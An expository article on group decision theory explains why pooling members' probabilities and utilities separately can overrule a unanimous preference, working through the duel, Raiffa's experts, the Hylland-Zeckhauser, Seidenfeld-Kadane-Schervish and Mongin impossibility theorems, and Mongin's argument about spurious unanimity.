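# Pooling a Group's Probabilities and Utilities Separately, and the Conflict with Unanimous Preference

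## How separate pooling can overrule a unanimous group

When a group must decide under uncertainty, its members can disagree about both what is likely and what is good. Under decision theory's standard rule for individuals, a person assigns probabilities to the ways the world might be, assigns numbers to the possible outcomes according to how good they are, and chooses the option with the highest probability-weighted total. Separate pooling extends this rule to groups. The group forms its probabilities from the members' probabilities alone and its values from the members' values alone, then chooses as one person with those probabilities and values would. Decision theorists have known since the 1960s that such a group will sometimes reject an option that every member prefers.

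### The duel

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an example. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel at dawn, though either can still back down. If they fight, one will win and the other will die. Each man values winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, and each is 85 percent sure he will win.

A *state* of the world specifies everything the people deciding are uncertain about. This example has two states. In one the first man would win the duel, and in the other the second man would. An *option* determines an outcome in each state. Fighting leads to a different man's death in each, while backing down leads to no duel in both. A *subjective probability* is a person's degree of confidence that a given state is the actual one. Each man assigns 0.85 to his own victory and 0.15 to his opponent's.

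*Utility* measures how much a person wants an outcome, and the size of the numbers matters as well as their order. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, explain the scale through gambles, with a good outcome and a bad one as the endpoints. The utility of any outcome in between depends on what chance of the good outcome, with the bad one as the alternative, the person would accept in exchange for it. For example, a man who assigns −5 to losing a duel, 0 to not fighting and 1 to winning would fight only if his chance of winning were better than five in six. That is his *break-even probability*, the value of p at which p × 1 + (1 − p) × (−5) = 0.

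At 85 percent, both men are just above the threshold for fighting. An option's *expected utility* is the sum of its utilities in each state, each multiplied by that state's probability. For each man, fighting has an expected utility of 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = +0.10, and backing down has 0, so each prefers to fight. At 80 percent, fighting would have an expected utility of −0.20, and both would back down.

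When the pair decides as a group by separate pooling with simple averages, the averaged utility of the duel is (1 − 5)/2, or −2, whichever man wins. The group therefore expects −2 from the duel and 0 from calling it off, so it calls it off. The averaged probability that the first man wins is 0.5, but any other probability would give the same result. Unequal weights would favor fighting only if the same man had more than 97 percent of the weight on utilities and more than 97 percent of the weight on probabilities.

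The group has violated the *ex ante Pareto condition*, which says that if every member prefers option A to option B while the outcome is still uncertain, each by their own probabilities and utilities, the group must prefer A too. Mongin and Pivato (2018), in *Social Evaluation under Risk and Uncertainty*, distinguish this condition from an ex post one, which applies to preferences after the uncertainty has gone. The men in the duel example agree only ex ante, because their preferences would no longer match once the duel was over.

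Gilboa and his co-authors argue only that the men's agreement gives society no reason to approve of the duel. They do not argue against the duel itself. Philippe Mongin, a philosopher and economist, had already named this kind of agreement *spurious unanimity*: people agree on an option although their reasons conflict, because their differences in belief and in value cancel out. Whether such agreement should bind a group is disputed, but Kurata and Nakamura (2025), in *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions*, still trace impossibility results in this field to spurious unanimity.

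One might suspect that the duel is a freak. It isn't. Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, a paper he wrote in 1997, gives a recipe for producing such cases. Take two people who rank a pair of outcomes, c and d, in opposite ways, and an event E that one of them thinks more likely than not and the other thinks less likely than not. Bet A pays c if E happens and d if it doesn't. Bet B pays the reverse. For either person, the expected utility of A minus that of B comes to

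[P(E) − P(not E)] × [U(c) − U(d)].

Both brackets are positive for the person who expects E and likes c better, and both are negative for the other person. The product is positive in either case, so both people prefer A.

Pooling can reverse the verdict because the group averages each bracket across people before multiplying. Suppose the first person is 90 percent sure of E and mildly prefers c, by 1 unit of utility, for a product of 0.8 × 1, or 0.8. The second gives E only 40 percent and strongly prefers d, by 3 units, for a product of (−0.2) × (−3), or 0.6. The averaged brackets are 0.3 and −1, and their product is −0.3, so the group picks B although both people prefer A. The group now considers E likely, as the first person does, and prefers d, as the second does, but neither person holds both views.

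The recipe works even when the two people's probabilities differ only slightly. Mongin shows that any difference is enough in the standard theory of subjective probability, which Leonard Savage published in 1954, provided that the two people rank some pair of outcomes in opposite ways. Savage's axioms then guarantee that there are events that one person considers more likely than not and the other considers less likely than not.

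### Harsanyi's theorem and the assumption of shared probabilities

There was reason to expect that a group could both respect unanimity and rank options by expected utility, because it can when everyone uses the same probabilities. In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi considered the case where the group and its members all rank options by expected utility, using the same probabilities. He proved that if the group also respects unanimity, its utility must be a weighted sum of the members' utilities.

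Gustafsson and Kowalczyk give an intuitive version of the proof. Ann likes apples, Bob likes strawberries, and both put coconuts last. There are two plans for sharing out fruit based on the toss of a fair coin.

- Under the first plan, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry, and tails gives both of them a coconut.
- Under the second plan, heads gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut, and tails gives Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry.

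Under either plan, Ann has an even chance of her apple and Bob an even chance of his strawberry. Each is indifferent between the plans, so a group that respects unanimity must be indifferent too. With the group's utility for everyone getting coconuts set at zero, the first plan is worth half the group's utility for Ann and Bob both getting their fruit. The second is worth half its utility for Ann alone getting hers plus half its utility for Bob alone getting his. Since the plans are equally good, the group's utility for satisfying both people is the sum of its utilities for satisfying each one alone. When only Ann's fruit is at stake, the group must rank prospects as Ann does, so its utility is hers multiplied by some weight. The theorem does not fix the weights. The unit of each person's scale is arbitrary, so the weights must reflect any comparison between one person's gains and another's.

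The argument depends on Bob thinking that heads and tails are equally likely. If he thinks heads is more likely, he prefers the first plan, which gives him his strawberry on heads. The members are then no longer unanimously indifferent, so unanimity no longer determines how the group must rank the plans.

Mongin and Pivato illustrate the difference with roulette and horse racing. In roulette the game fixes the probabilities, whereas in horse racing bettors have to form their own, which typically differ. Harsanyi's theorem applies to cases like roulette, where everyone shares the same probabilities. The duel is like horse racing, and it could not arise with shared probabilities, because the first man's chance of winning and its complement could not both exceed five in six. In 1995 Mongin proved that Harsanyi's reasoning does not extend to people with differing beliefs. In their obituary, *Philippe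 Mongin (1950-2020)*, Baccelli and Pivato (2020) write that the ex ante Pareto condition is essentially incompatible with differing beliefs unless one person dictates.

Harsanyi defended his assumption on the grounds that rational people with the same information will arrive at the same beliefs. On this view, disagreement about probabilities is only a difference in information, which people can remove by talking. In *Agents in Discord*, Metschl gives what seems to me the obvious reply, which is that a decision often cannot wait until people have finished talking, and the information that would settle the matter may not exist.

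### Why keep facts and values apart

One reason to use separate pooling, even though it can overrule a unanimous group, is that individuals already keep their beliefs and values separate. *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making* (Hylland and Zeckhauser, 1979) starts from the textbook picture of a rational person, who settles what to believe and what to value independently of each other. Someone who thinks rain is unlikely because they have planned a picnic is making a mistake. A group that let its members' wishes influence its forecasts would make the same mistake.

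Also, the people who know most about the facts are often not the people whose values should count. A hydrologist can judge better than the residents of a valley how often the river will flood, but that doesn't mean the hydrologist should decide how much the residents ought to mind losing their homes. Metschl argues that in public decisions generally, a society owes respect to its members' aims and values, but it is less clear that it owes the same respect to their factual beliefs. A planner who serves people's interests may feel free to consult better evidence than their opinions.

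Organizations can have the same division of labor. Michael Bacharach's *Group Decisions in the Face of Differences of Opinion* (1975) considers an executive whose main problem is to resolve differences about the facts among a panel of disinterested consultants. Seaver's *Assessment of Group Preferences and Group Uncertainty for Decision Making* (1976) mentions a parole board whose members disagree about how likely a prisoner is to commit another crime. That is a factual question, which evidence can help answer. The board must also judge how much risk to the public a prisoner's freedom is worth, and there is no reason to expect its best forecaster to be the best judge of that.

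These are good reasons to pool probabilities and utilities separately. But the calculation then doesn't use the members' preferences between the actual options, even when they all prefer the same one.

### Raiffa's panel of experts

In an older example similar to the duel, the people who agree are advisers with no stake of their own. In his textbook *Decision Analysis* (1968), Howard Raiffa imagined a decision maker who asks a panel of experts how likely various scenarios are and how desirable the outcomes would be. Gilboa and colleagues report that Raiffa noticed every expert may prefer one option while the averaged probabilities and averaged utilities favor another.

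Metschl works through an adapted version with two people, Alice and Bob, two options, x and y, and two possible states.

| | Alice | Bob | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of state 1 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.45 |
| Probability of state 2 | 0.8 | 0.3 | 0.55 |
| Utility of x in states 1 and 2 | 10 and 3 | 2 and 9 | 6 and 6 |
| Utility of y in states 1 and 2 | 1 and 6 | 9 and 2 | 5 and 4 |
| Expected utility of x | 4.4 | 4.1 | 6.0 |
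| Expected utility of y | 5.0 | 6.9 | 4.45 |

Alice and Bob both prefer y, Alice because she expects state 2, where y suits her better, and Bob because he expects state 1, where y suits him better. When their probabilities and utilities are averaged, however, x beats y by 6 to 4.45. As in the duel, x has the higher averaged utility in both states, so it would still win if their probabilities were combined in some other way.

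Raiffa concluded that the decision maker should follow the averaged figures and overrule the panel. That is harder to accept than stopping a duel, because society can form its own view of a duel and can see that the two men cannot both be right about who will win. Raiffa's decision maker, as Metschl points out, has no opinion apart from what the experts supply. A decision maker who chooses x therefore rejects the only recommendation available because of figures that no expert endorses. But the experts who recommend y contradict each other about the facts, and a decision maker who asked for their probabilities presumably meant to use them.

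Pooling methods other than averaging can also overrule a unanimous group. Seaver quotes a theorem that Raiffa credited to Richard Zeckhauser and stated without proof. According to the theorem, for any procedure that pools probabilities and utilities separately and lets no single expert dictate both, "you can always concoct an example" in which the experts all agree and the procedure overrules them. Zeckhauser and Aanund Hylland published a proof of a theorem of this kind in 1979.

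### What can give way

One of the conditions must be given up, and one candidate is the full unanimity condition. Without it, the group may call off the duel, and Raiffa's decision maker may choose x. Mongin reported that most writers on the problem preferred this to giving up the group's own rationality, as he did, though for a different reason. Few of them would drop unanimity altogether. The usual proposal is to keep it for cases where the members agree on their reasons as well as their conclusions.

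Instead of pooling separately, a group can calculate each member's expected utility from that member's own beliefs and values, then average the results. Alice and Bob would then choose y, with an average expected utility of 5.95 against 4.25, and the duelists would choose to duel, with +0.10 against 0. This method never overrules a unanimous preference, but the group's preferences don't come from a single set of group probabilities.

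The group can also stop ranking every pair of options by expected utility. Mongin, in *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, divides writers into those who give up the Pareto condition and those who give up the requirement that the group follow expected utility. The simplest version of the second approach ranks one option above another only when every member does. This respects unanimity by construction but leaves options unranked wherever members disagree. More ambitious versions let the group's probabilities be imprecise and leave options unranked only where the imprecision affects the ranking. But Nakamura (2025), in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*, proves for a broad class of these versions that the group must still ignore at least one member unless there is a probability distribution that all the members regard as most plausible.

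## The impossibility theorems and why they hold

The theorem that Raiffa credited to Zeckhauser is about rules for forming a group's views. A *profile* lists every member's probabilities and utilities, and a rule turns each profile into one set of probabilities and one set of utilities for the group. A rule might average the members' numbers, multiply them, take the median, or give the oldest member half the weight. A case where averaging goes wrong doesn't show that the other rules fail, and there are infinitely many of them. Hylland and Zeckhauser instead listed conditions that a reasonable rule should meet and proved that no rule meets them all.

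### Hylland and Zeckhauser's conditions

There are five conditions.

1. The rule gives an answer for every profile, however odd.
2. The group satisfies the ex ante Pareto condition, which theorists also call *weak Pareto* because it applies only when every single member has a strict preference.
3. There is no *belief dictator*, a member whose probabilities become the group's whatever the others believe.
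4. The rule pools probabilities and utilities separately.
5. If all the members assign the same probabilities, the group assigns them too.

The theorem is that no rule can satisfy all of these conditions. A rule that satisfies the four conditions other than the ban on a belief dictator must have a belief dictator. As Hylland and Zeckhauser put it, "only trivial (dictatorial) aggregation procedures for beliefs are possible."

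The fifth condition, combined with the fourth, helps determine the group's utility. When the members agree on the probabilities, the group adopts them, and Harsanyi's theorem applies. The group's utility must then be a weighted sum of the members' utilities, with no negative weights and at least one positive weight. Under separate pooling, the group's utility cannot change when only the members' beliefs change, so it must be the same weighted sum when they disagree. Only the group's beliefs remain to be settled.

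### A bet that defeats every compromise

A bet on an event E between two people and a bookmaker shows why no compromise belief works. The two people must both accept the bet or both refuse it, and each gets 0 if they refuse. If they accept, person 1 gains 0.3 if E doesn't happen and loses 0.7 if it does, while person 2 gains 0.3 if E happens and loses 0.7 if it doesn't. The two stakes are separate, so neither person's loss is the other's gain.

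If E has probability p, the bet is worth 0.3 × (1 − p) − 0.7 × p, or 0.3 − p, to person 1. It is worth p − 0.7 to person 2, by the same arithmetic. More generally, the bookmaker can set the stakes so that the bet is worth t1 − p to person 1 and p − t2 to person 2, where t1 and t2 are their break-even probabilities. Person 1 wants the bet if E is less likely than t1, and person 2 wants it if E is more likely than t2.

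Now suppose that person 1 thinks E has probability 0.1 and person 2 thinks it has probability 0.9.

| Probability of E | Worth to person 1 | Worth to person 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 (person 1's belief) | +0.2 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 (the average) | −0.2 | −0.2 |
| 0.9 (person 2's belief) | −0.6 | +0.2 |

Each person, going by their own belief, expects to gain 0.2, so both want to accept. At the averaged probability of 0.5, the bet has an expected loss of 0.2 for each of them. Any weighted sum of −0.2 and −0.2 is negative, so the group refuses the bet however it weighs one person's gains against the other's, even though both members want to accept.

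Choosing a group probability other than 0.5 does not avoid the problem. Suppose the group settles on 0.2, close to person 1's view. At that probability, the bet with its original stakes is worth +0.1 to person 1 and −0.5 to person 2, so a group that gave person 1 more than five times the weight would accept it. But the bookmaker can change the stakes so that person 1 breaks even at 0.15. By their own belief, person 1 still expects to gain 0.05. At the group's probability of 0.2, however, person 1 expects to lose 0.05 and person 2 expects to lose 0.5, so the group refuses again. The bookmaker can do this for any group probability strictly between the members' own by setting t1 between person 1's belief and the group's, and t2 between the group's and person 2's.

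This step requires separate pooling. The group's probability depends only on the members' probabilities, 0.1 and 0.9, so it stays the same when the stakes change. If it could also depend on the stakes, it might be 0.12 for one bet and 0.3 for another.

The group's probability cannot lie outside the members' range. Suppose it is 0.95, and the bookmaker offers both people a bet at the same stake, with an expected value of 0.92 − p to anyone who gives the event probability p. Person 1 expects to gain 0.82 and person 2 expects to gain 0.02, but the group expects to lose 0.03. So the group's probability has to equal one member's exactly. Hylland and Zeckhauser's full theorem shows that, for any number of people, a single member's beliefs determine the group's in every profile.

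### Why the belief dictator's values take over too

The same bet also rules out a group that has a belief dictator but takes everyone's values into account. The group cannot, for example, take its probabilities from the member who knows most and weigh all the members' interests equally.

Let the group adopt person 1's belief of 0.1, and let it give weight w1 to person 1's utility and w2 to person 2's. Person 2's break-even probability stays at 0.7. The bet is then worth

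w1 × (t1 − 0.1) − w2 × 0.6

to the group. At the original stakes, with t1 at 0.3, the group accepts only if w1 is more than three times w2. If the bookmaker lowers t1 to 0.11, both people still want the bet, since person 1 expects to gain 0.01 and person 2 still expects to gain 0.2. The group now accepts only if w1 is more than 60 times w2. With t1 at 0.101 the ratio has to exceed 600. The people are the same throughout and only the bookmaker's terms have changed, so there is no reason for the weights to change either. With fixed weights, the group can accept every bet of this kind only if w2 is zero.

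The reason is that person 2 wants the bet because of a belief that the group has rejected. According to the group's probabilities, the bet is a loss of 0.6 for person 2. A group that gives any weight to that loss will sometimes refuse the bet when person 1's gain is tiny.

If the hydrologist is a member of the group and the group always adopts the hydrologist's probabilities, the hydrologist is a belief dictator, which Hylland and Zeckhauser's conclusion allows. But the group will overrule unanimous preferences unless the hydrologist's values also determine its choices, which the division of labor between the hydrologist and the valley's residents was supposed to prevent.

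### Dick and Jane

In 1989 Teddy Seidenfeld, Joseph Kadane and Mark Schervish showed that usually no method can find a compromise between two people, even one that looks at each person's probabilities and utilities together. Avoiding separate pooling therefore does not usually remove the conflict.

Their example has two people, Dick and Jane, and three prizes. Both rank the same prize first and the same prize last, so their utilities for those can be set at 1 and 0. The middle prize has a utility of 0.1 for Dick and 0.4 for Jane. Dick gives an event E a probability of 0.1, and Jane gives it 0.3. Each person's outlook is then a point on a graph, with the probability of E on the horizontal axis and the utility of the middle prize on the vertical axis, so Dick is at (0.1, 0.1) and Jane is at (0.3, 0.4). The group's outlook must also be a point on this graph, and the task is to find one that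 never conflicts with a preference the two share.

Most points are easy to rule out. Consider the hybrid at (0.1, 0.4), which combines Dick's probability for E with Jane's utility for the middle prize. Suppose the choice is between a 60 percent chance of a ticket that pays the best prize if E happens and a 40 percent chance of the middle prize whether or not E happens. The ticket option has an expected utility of 0.06 for Dick, against 0.04 for the alternative, and 0.18 for Jane, against 0.16, so both prefer the ticket. At the hybrid point, the ticket option is still worth 0.06, because the probability is Dick's, but the alternative is worth 0.16, because the utility is Jane's. The hybrid therefore ranks the alternative higher, contrary to their unanimous preference.

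On the graph, the outlooks that are indifferent in this choice form a straight line, with Dick and Jane on one side and the hybrid on the other. Other choices of this kind produce other straight lines. For any point off the segment joining Dick to Jane, some line separates it from both of them, so in the corresponding choice Dick and Jane agree and the outlook at that point has the opposite preference. That leaves only the outlooks on the segment, which average Dick's and Jane's numbers using the same weights for probability as for utility.

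To eliminate the inside of the segment takes a curve. Consider two options.

- Option F gives the middle prize if E happens, and a 5 percent chance of the best prize if it doesn't.
- Option G gives a 50 percent chance of the best prize if E happens, and the worst prize if it doesn't.

For Dick, F is worth 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.05 = 0.055, and G is worth 0.05. For Jane, F is worth 0.155 and G is worth 0.15, so both prefer F. At the midpoint of the segment between them, (0.2, 0.25), F is worth 0.09 and G is worth 0.10, so a group at that point chooses G.

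The outlooks that are indifferent between F and G lie on the hyperbola u = 0.55 − 0.05/p, where p is the probability of E and u is the utility of the middle prize. Dick and Jane are both above this curve, but it bulges upward between them, so most of the segment joining them is below it. Only the parts of the segment near the two ends, where p is less than about 0.118 or more than about 0.282, are above it. Changing the 5 percent in F toward 4.5 and the 50 percent in G toward 50.5 moves the hyperbola up until it passes through Dick's and Jane's points, with the rest of the segment below it. Every compromise on the segment is therefore below some hyperbola that Dick and Jane are both above, which leaves only their own two points.

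The algebra behind the curve is short. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, and the average of two products is not usually the product of the two averages. A ticket that pays the middle prize if E happens is worth 0.01 to Dick and 0.12 to Jane, which averages 0.065. But a person at the midpoint would value it at 0.2 × 0.25, or 0.05. For a group that gives Dick weight w and Jane weight 1 − w, the gap is

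w × (1 − w) × (difference in probability) × (difference in utility),

which here comes to 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.3, or 0.015. It disappears only if one person has all the weight, or if the two agree about either the probability or the utility.

The formula also shows that small disagreements produce small gaps. If Dick and Jane disagreed by only 0.01 on each number, the gap at the midpoint would be 0.000025, and the group would overrule them only in choices that were almost ties. The theorem treats this disagreement the same as one between 0.1 and 0.9, because it considers only whether the group ever overrules its members, not how much they lose when it does.

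### Tom and Mary

The same numbers also show that separate pooling discards the information about which probability goes with which utility. Tom has Dick's probability and Jane's utility, and Mary has Jane's probability and Dick's utility. The two couples therefore have the same probabilities, 0.1 and 0.3, and the same utilities, 0.1 and 0.4, but paired differently.

Both couples consider option F again, this time against option H, which gives a 25 percent chance of the best prize if E happens and a 20 percent chance of the middle prize if it doesn't.

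| | Probability of E | Utility of middle prize | Expected utility of F | Expected utility of H |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dick | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.055 | 0.043 |
| Jane | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.155 | 0.131 |
| Tom | 0.1 | 0.4 | 0.085 | 0.097 |
| Mary | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.065 | 0.089 |

Dick and Jane both prefer F, while Tom and Mary both prefer H. If each couple's probabilities and utilities are listed separately and without names, the two couples' lists are identical. Any formula that uses only these lists therefore gives both couples the same answer, which conflicts with the shared preference of at least one couple. Simple averaging gives F and H 0.09 each, a tie that matches neither couple's preference.

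If the names are put back on the sheets, a rule can give different people different weights, and so it can treat the two couples differently. But if Dick and Tom are listed first and Jane and Mary second, the sheet of probabilities is 0.1, 0.3 for both couples, so separate pooling must give both the same group probability. By the hyperbola argument, that probability must be 0.1 or 0.3 for Dick and Jane, and the corresponding argument gives the same two options for Tom and Mary. If the rule picks 0.1, the group's utility must be Dick's for the first couple and Tom's for the second. So the rule can avoid overruling either couple only by taking both numbers from the first person on the list, or both from the second.

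### Mongin's theorem for larger groups

Mongin (1995), in *Consistent Bayesian Aggregation*, extended the argument to any number of people, starting from Savage's axioms. In *The Paradox of the Bayesian Experts*, he proved the same results in a simpler framework, where the outcomes can themselves be lotteries with known odds. Like the 1989 theorem, Mongin's theorem concerns a single profile and makes no assumption about how the group arrived at its probabilities and utilities. It requires only that the group has probabilities and utilities, ranks options by expected utility, and respects unanimity.

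The theorem also assumes that the members differ enough from one another. Mongin's condition on utilities is *affine independence*, which means that nobody's utility function can be built by scaling the others', adding them together and adding a constant. Equivalently, for each member there must be two prospects that this member ranks one above the other and that leave everyone else indifferent. The condition holds if each person cares about something that nobody else cares about, such as the color of their own kitchen. The matching condition on probabilities, *linear independence*, is that no member's probabilities are a weighted combination of the others', even if weights can be negative.

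With weak Pareto, the results are as follows.

- If the members' utilities are independent, some member is a belief dictator.
- If their probabilities are independent, some member is a *value dictator*, whose utilities are the group's.
- If both are independent, one member is both.

It may look as though the first two have the wrong conclusions attached, since diversity in values leads to a dictator over beliefs. The proof explains why. A group that respects unanimity must, by Harsanyi's reasoning, value every option at a weighted sum of what the members expect from it, each by their own beliefs. Let a1, a2 and so on be the weights, and set everyone's utility for some neutral outcome at zero. An outcome x that arrives for certain is then worth

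u0(x) = a1 u1(x) + a2 u2(x) + …

to the group, where u0 is the group's utility and the others are the members'. Suppose instead that x arrives only in state s, with the neutral outcome in every other state. The group values this at x's utility times the group's own probability for s, but it must also value it at the weighted sum of what the members expect:

p0(s) u0(x) = a1 p1(s) u1(x) + a2 p2(s) u2(x) + …

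Multiplying the first equation by p0(s) and subtracting the second gives

a1 [p0(s) − p1(s)] u1(x) + a2 [p0(s) − p2(s)] u2(x) + … = 0.

This has to hold for every outcome, so the total must stay at zero when we move between the two prospects that matter only to person 1. That move changes only u1, so a1 × [p0(s) − p1(s)] must be zero. Either person 1 has no weight, or the group's probability for s is the same as person 1's. Because the private goods let the proof examine the members one at a time, the same argument applies to every other member in every state. Each member with nonzero weight must therefore share the group's beliefs. If no two members have the same beliefs, only one of them can have any weight.

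*Strong Pareto* requires the group to prefer A to B whenever at least one member prefers A and nobody prefers B. There is no solution under this condition if members' beliefs differ, because it forces all the weights to be positive, and then, by the argument above, every member must have the group's beliefs. Even dictatorship fails. Suppose one member prefers one of two colors for their kitchen, and everyone else, including the dictator, is indifferent. A group that copied the dictator would also be indifferent, but strong Pareto requires it to prefer the color that member prefers.

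Mongin also considers a version that requires only that the group be indifferent whenever everyone is. This allows one more solution, an *inverse dictator*, where the group has one member's beliefs and the exact opposite of that member's utilities. The group is then indifferent whenever that member is, but it reverses all of that member's strict preferences. Weak Pareto rules this out, because independent utilities guarantee that there are some prospects that everyone ranks in the same way.

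The theorem applies even when nobody pools probabilities or utilities, as an example of Mongin's shows. An insurer consults a panel of experts about which version of a new policy to sell, but doesn't know how to elicit probabilities from them. Instead, the insurer asks each expert to rank the versions, then tries to form a ranking that respects every preference they all share. If the insurer's ranking is to follow expected utility, it must correspond to some probabilities and utilities, and when the experts are sufficiently diverse, these must be the probabilities and utilities of a single expert. Nakamura accordingly traces the difficulty to a tension between the group's rationality and the Pareto principle, neither of which involves pooling.

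Comparing different people's utilities doesn't avoid the impossibility either. Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem of 1951 is the best-known negative result about group choice. As Metschl explains, Arrow assumed that the group knows only each person's ranking and can't compare one person's gains with another's. Relaxing that assumption weakens Arrow's result. Here the weights a1, a2 and so on already allow for any such comparison, and the proof holds whatever their values.

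Letting people follow a more permissive theory than expected utility does not avoid the impossibility either. Zuber (2015), in *Harsanyi's theorem without the sure-thing principle*, considers a wide class of theories, including several that let people be cautious when they don't trust their probabilities. Roughly, he requires that a person can rank every pair of options, follows expected utility when the odds are known, and never ranks an option lower if it is at least as good in every state. He assumes that the members are diverse in Mongin's sense, and that both they and the group follow theories in this class. Strong Pareto can then hold only if the members and the group all follow expected utility and share the same beliefs, so shared beliefs are not enough if people are cautious in this way.

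### What each theorem assumes

| | Size of group | Profiles affected | Assumes separate pooling? | What is left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hylland and Zeckhauser | Two or more | At least one for every rule without a belief dictator | Yes | Rules with a belief dictator |
| Seidenfeld, Kadane and Schervish | Two | Every pair who differ in both probabilities and utilities, unless their utilities are directly opposed | No | The two members' own outlooks |
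| Mongin | Two or more | Every sufficiently diverse profile | No | One member's outlook under weak Pareto, nothing under strong Pareto |

Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem is in one way the weakest of the three. It shows that any rule without a dictator fails on some profile, but that could be as few as one in a million. The other two theorems rule out that possibility because they apply to each diverse profile separately.

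Hylland and Zeckhauser's result is stronger in another way, because their dictator determines the group's beliefs no matter what the other members think. Mongin's belief dictator is only a member whose probabilities match the group's in a given profile. Metschl's summary of these results gives the dictator the stronger kind of control, but a theorem about one profile can't establish that. For example, a rule could give the group the probabilities and utilities of whichever member has the most central beliefs. The group would copy someone in every profile, so it would never overrule a unanimous preference, but no one would have permanent control, because a member could lose the position by becoming more extreme. Hylland and Zeckhauser exclude this rule because it violates separate pooling, since whose values the group adopts depends on what the members believe. It may also be a poor way to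 run a group, because members with less central beliefs have no say over values, even if they have the most at stake.

All three theorems concern how the group would rank every possible bet, including bets that no one will ever offer. When a committee compares two particular proposals, separate pooling may favor the one that every member prefers. But the committee can't guarantee this before it knows what the proposals will be.

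### Where the theorems do not apply

If the members share the same beliefs, Harsanyi's theorem applies and the group can give weight to everyone's values. According to Kurata and Nakamura, earlier work showed that, when each person has a single set of probabilities, a group that respects unanimity can give weight to all its members' tastes only in this case. They mean groups with diverse tastes, because people who share the same values are also an exception. Business partners who all want to maximize the firm's profit, and disagree only about the forecasts, can adopt any weighted average of their probabilities without violating unanimity. If Dick and Jane both gave the middle prize a utility of 0.1, a ticket for it would be worth 0.2 × 0.1, or 0.02, at the midpoint, which is the average of Dick's 0.01 and Jane's 0.03.

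In groups of three or more, there can also be a compromise when some members' views are combinations of other members' views. Suppose a town may get a park, a library, both or neither. The first resident values only the park, the second values only the library, and the third values both, with each valued item worth 1. They give an event E probabilities of 0.7, 0.5 and 0.1. Let the group value every option at the first resident's expected utility, plus three times the second's, plus the third's. Because all the weights are positive, the group never overrules a unanimous preference and satisfies even strong Pareto. Its valuations also match those of a single person who gives E a probability of 0.4, values the park at 2 and values the library at 4, a probability and a set of utilities that no resident holds. For example, a plan to build the park only if E happens is worth 0.7 to the first resident,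 0 to the second and 0.1 to the third, for a weighted total of 0.8, which is 0.4 × 2. A plan to build the library only if E happens has a weighted total of 1.6, which is 0.4 × 4.

The weights in this example are fitted to the residents' beliefs. If the first resident's probability rose from 0.7 to 0.8, the same weights would imply a probability of 0.45 for choices about the park and 0.40 for choices about the library. No single person could have both, so the group would need new weights. The example therefore doesn't provide a rule that works across all profiles, which Hylland and Zeckhauser's theorem still rules out.

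Mongin's independence conditions matter, and they can be hard to satisfy in large groups. Independent probabilities for n people require at least n states, and independent utilities require at least n + 1 outcomes. A hundred voters choosing among policies with three possible outcomes can't have independent utilities, and if they are uncertain among only three states, they can't have independent probabilities either. Mongin calls the conditions for three or more people more technical and harder to interpret than the ones for two. Whether utilities are independent depends largely on how finely the outcomes are described. If the three outcomes are "taxes rise", "taxes fall" and "taxes stay the same", the voters' utilities can't be independent. If an outcome specifies what each voter's household ends up with, and each voter cares mainly about their own household, independence is easy to satisfy.

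The last exception is for two people with directly opposed values, such as two heirs dividing a fixed sum, each of whom wants as much of it as possible. Suppose the first thinks E has probability 0.6 and the second thinks it has probability 0.5. At any price between 50 and 60 cents, the first will want to buy a ticket that pays a dollar if E happens, and the second will want to sell it. They will agree on no trades in the other direction. A group with the first heir's values approves of all these trades if its probability for E is 0.6 or more, so it could settle on 0.7. This amounts to counting the first heir's expected utility twice and the second's once, since 2 × 0.6 − 0.5 is 0.7. The group has no belief dictator and satisfies strong Pareto, but it wants the first heir to have all the money and is more confident about E than either heir.

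## First view: unanimity binds only when the reasons agree

Most writers who give up the ex ante Pareto condition do so to keep the group's expected utility ranking, so they need a separate argument that groups ought to follow expected utility. Mongin argued more directly, without a theorem, that a unanimous preference has no authority over the group when the reasons behind it conflict.

### Why a shared preference may not be a reason

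Mongin first separates the Pareto condition from two principles that people confuse with it. Democratic sovereignty requires a state to carry out what its citizens decide, but a vote need not reveal a preference. Voters can elect a president unanimously for tactical reasons even though many of them prefer another candidate. A welfare principle requires society to choose whatever makes everyone better off, but people sometimes prefer what is worse for them, as when a smoker who would be better off stopping prefers to continue. The Pareto condition concerns only preferences, so it needs a separate defense.

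Mongin then considers an observer, such as a policymaker, who ranks options on society's behalf. His argument has three premises.

1. The observer must have reasons for ranking one option above another.
2. The members' preferences between the options are not in themselves reasons. They may express only tastes, or the members may have overlooked some of the consequences.
3. The observer's reasons must come from the members' preferences and the members' own reasons for them. The observer adds no independent view of what is likely or good.

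Given the second premise, only the members' reasons can guide the observer, who can adopt them if they agree. If they conflict, the observer cannot adopt them all, and the third premise rules out using a further principle to choose among them. The observer then has no reason to share the unanimous preference.

The observer has no reason to oppose it either. Spurious unanimity doesn't show that the option is bad, and Mongin says that the observer's deliberation has no determinate outcome. He also assumes that every member is rational and can defend their preference, so the problem is not bad reasoning.

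Mongin's main example is a bridge. L is a poor country with old crafts, simple farming and a peaceful social life. Across the river is T, which has grown rich quickly but damaged its traditions and environment in the process. An international organization will pay for a bridge between them once the people of L agree. One camp in L thinks the old way of life is backward, expects the bridge to bring in enough goods, people and techniques to end it, and welcomes this. The other camp treasures the old way of life, thinks L is too small to interest T's businessmen, and expects only a little more convenience. Everyone in L wants the bridge, but he argues that the organization should not treat this agreement as a case for funding it.

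One camp will be disappointed, since the old way of life will either survive the bridge or not. The organization could still have good reason to build if it studied the likely trade, concluded that the effects would be small, and agreed that L's traditions are worth keeping. But then it would be siding with the second camp on both the facts and the values, and the first camp's support would add nothing to the case.

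A defender of the Pareto condition should reject the second premise. If people's wanting something is a reason to let them have it, then the people of L have given the organization a reason, whatever they expect from the bridge. Mongin's examples show that such a reason can be outweighed, as the smoker's preference might be, but it is harder to show that the reason never existed.

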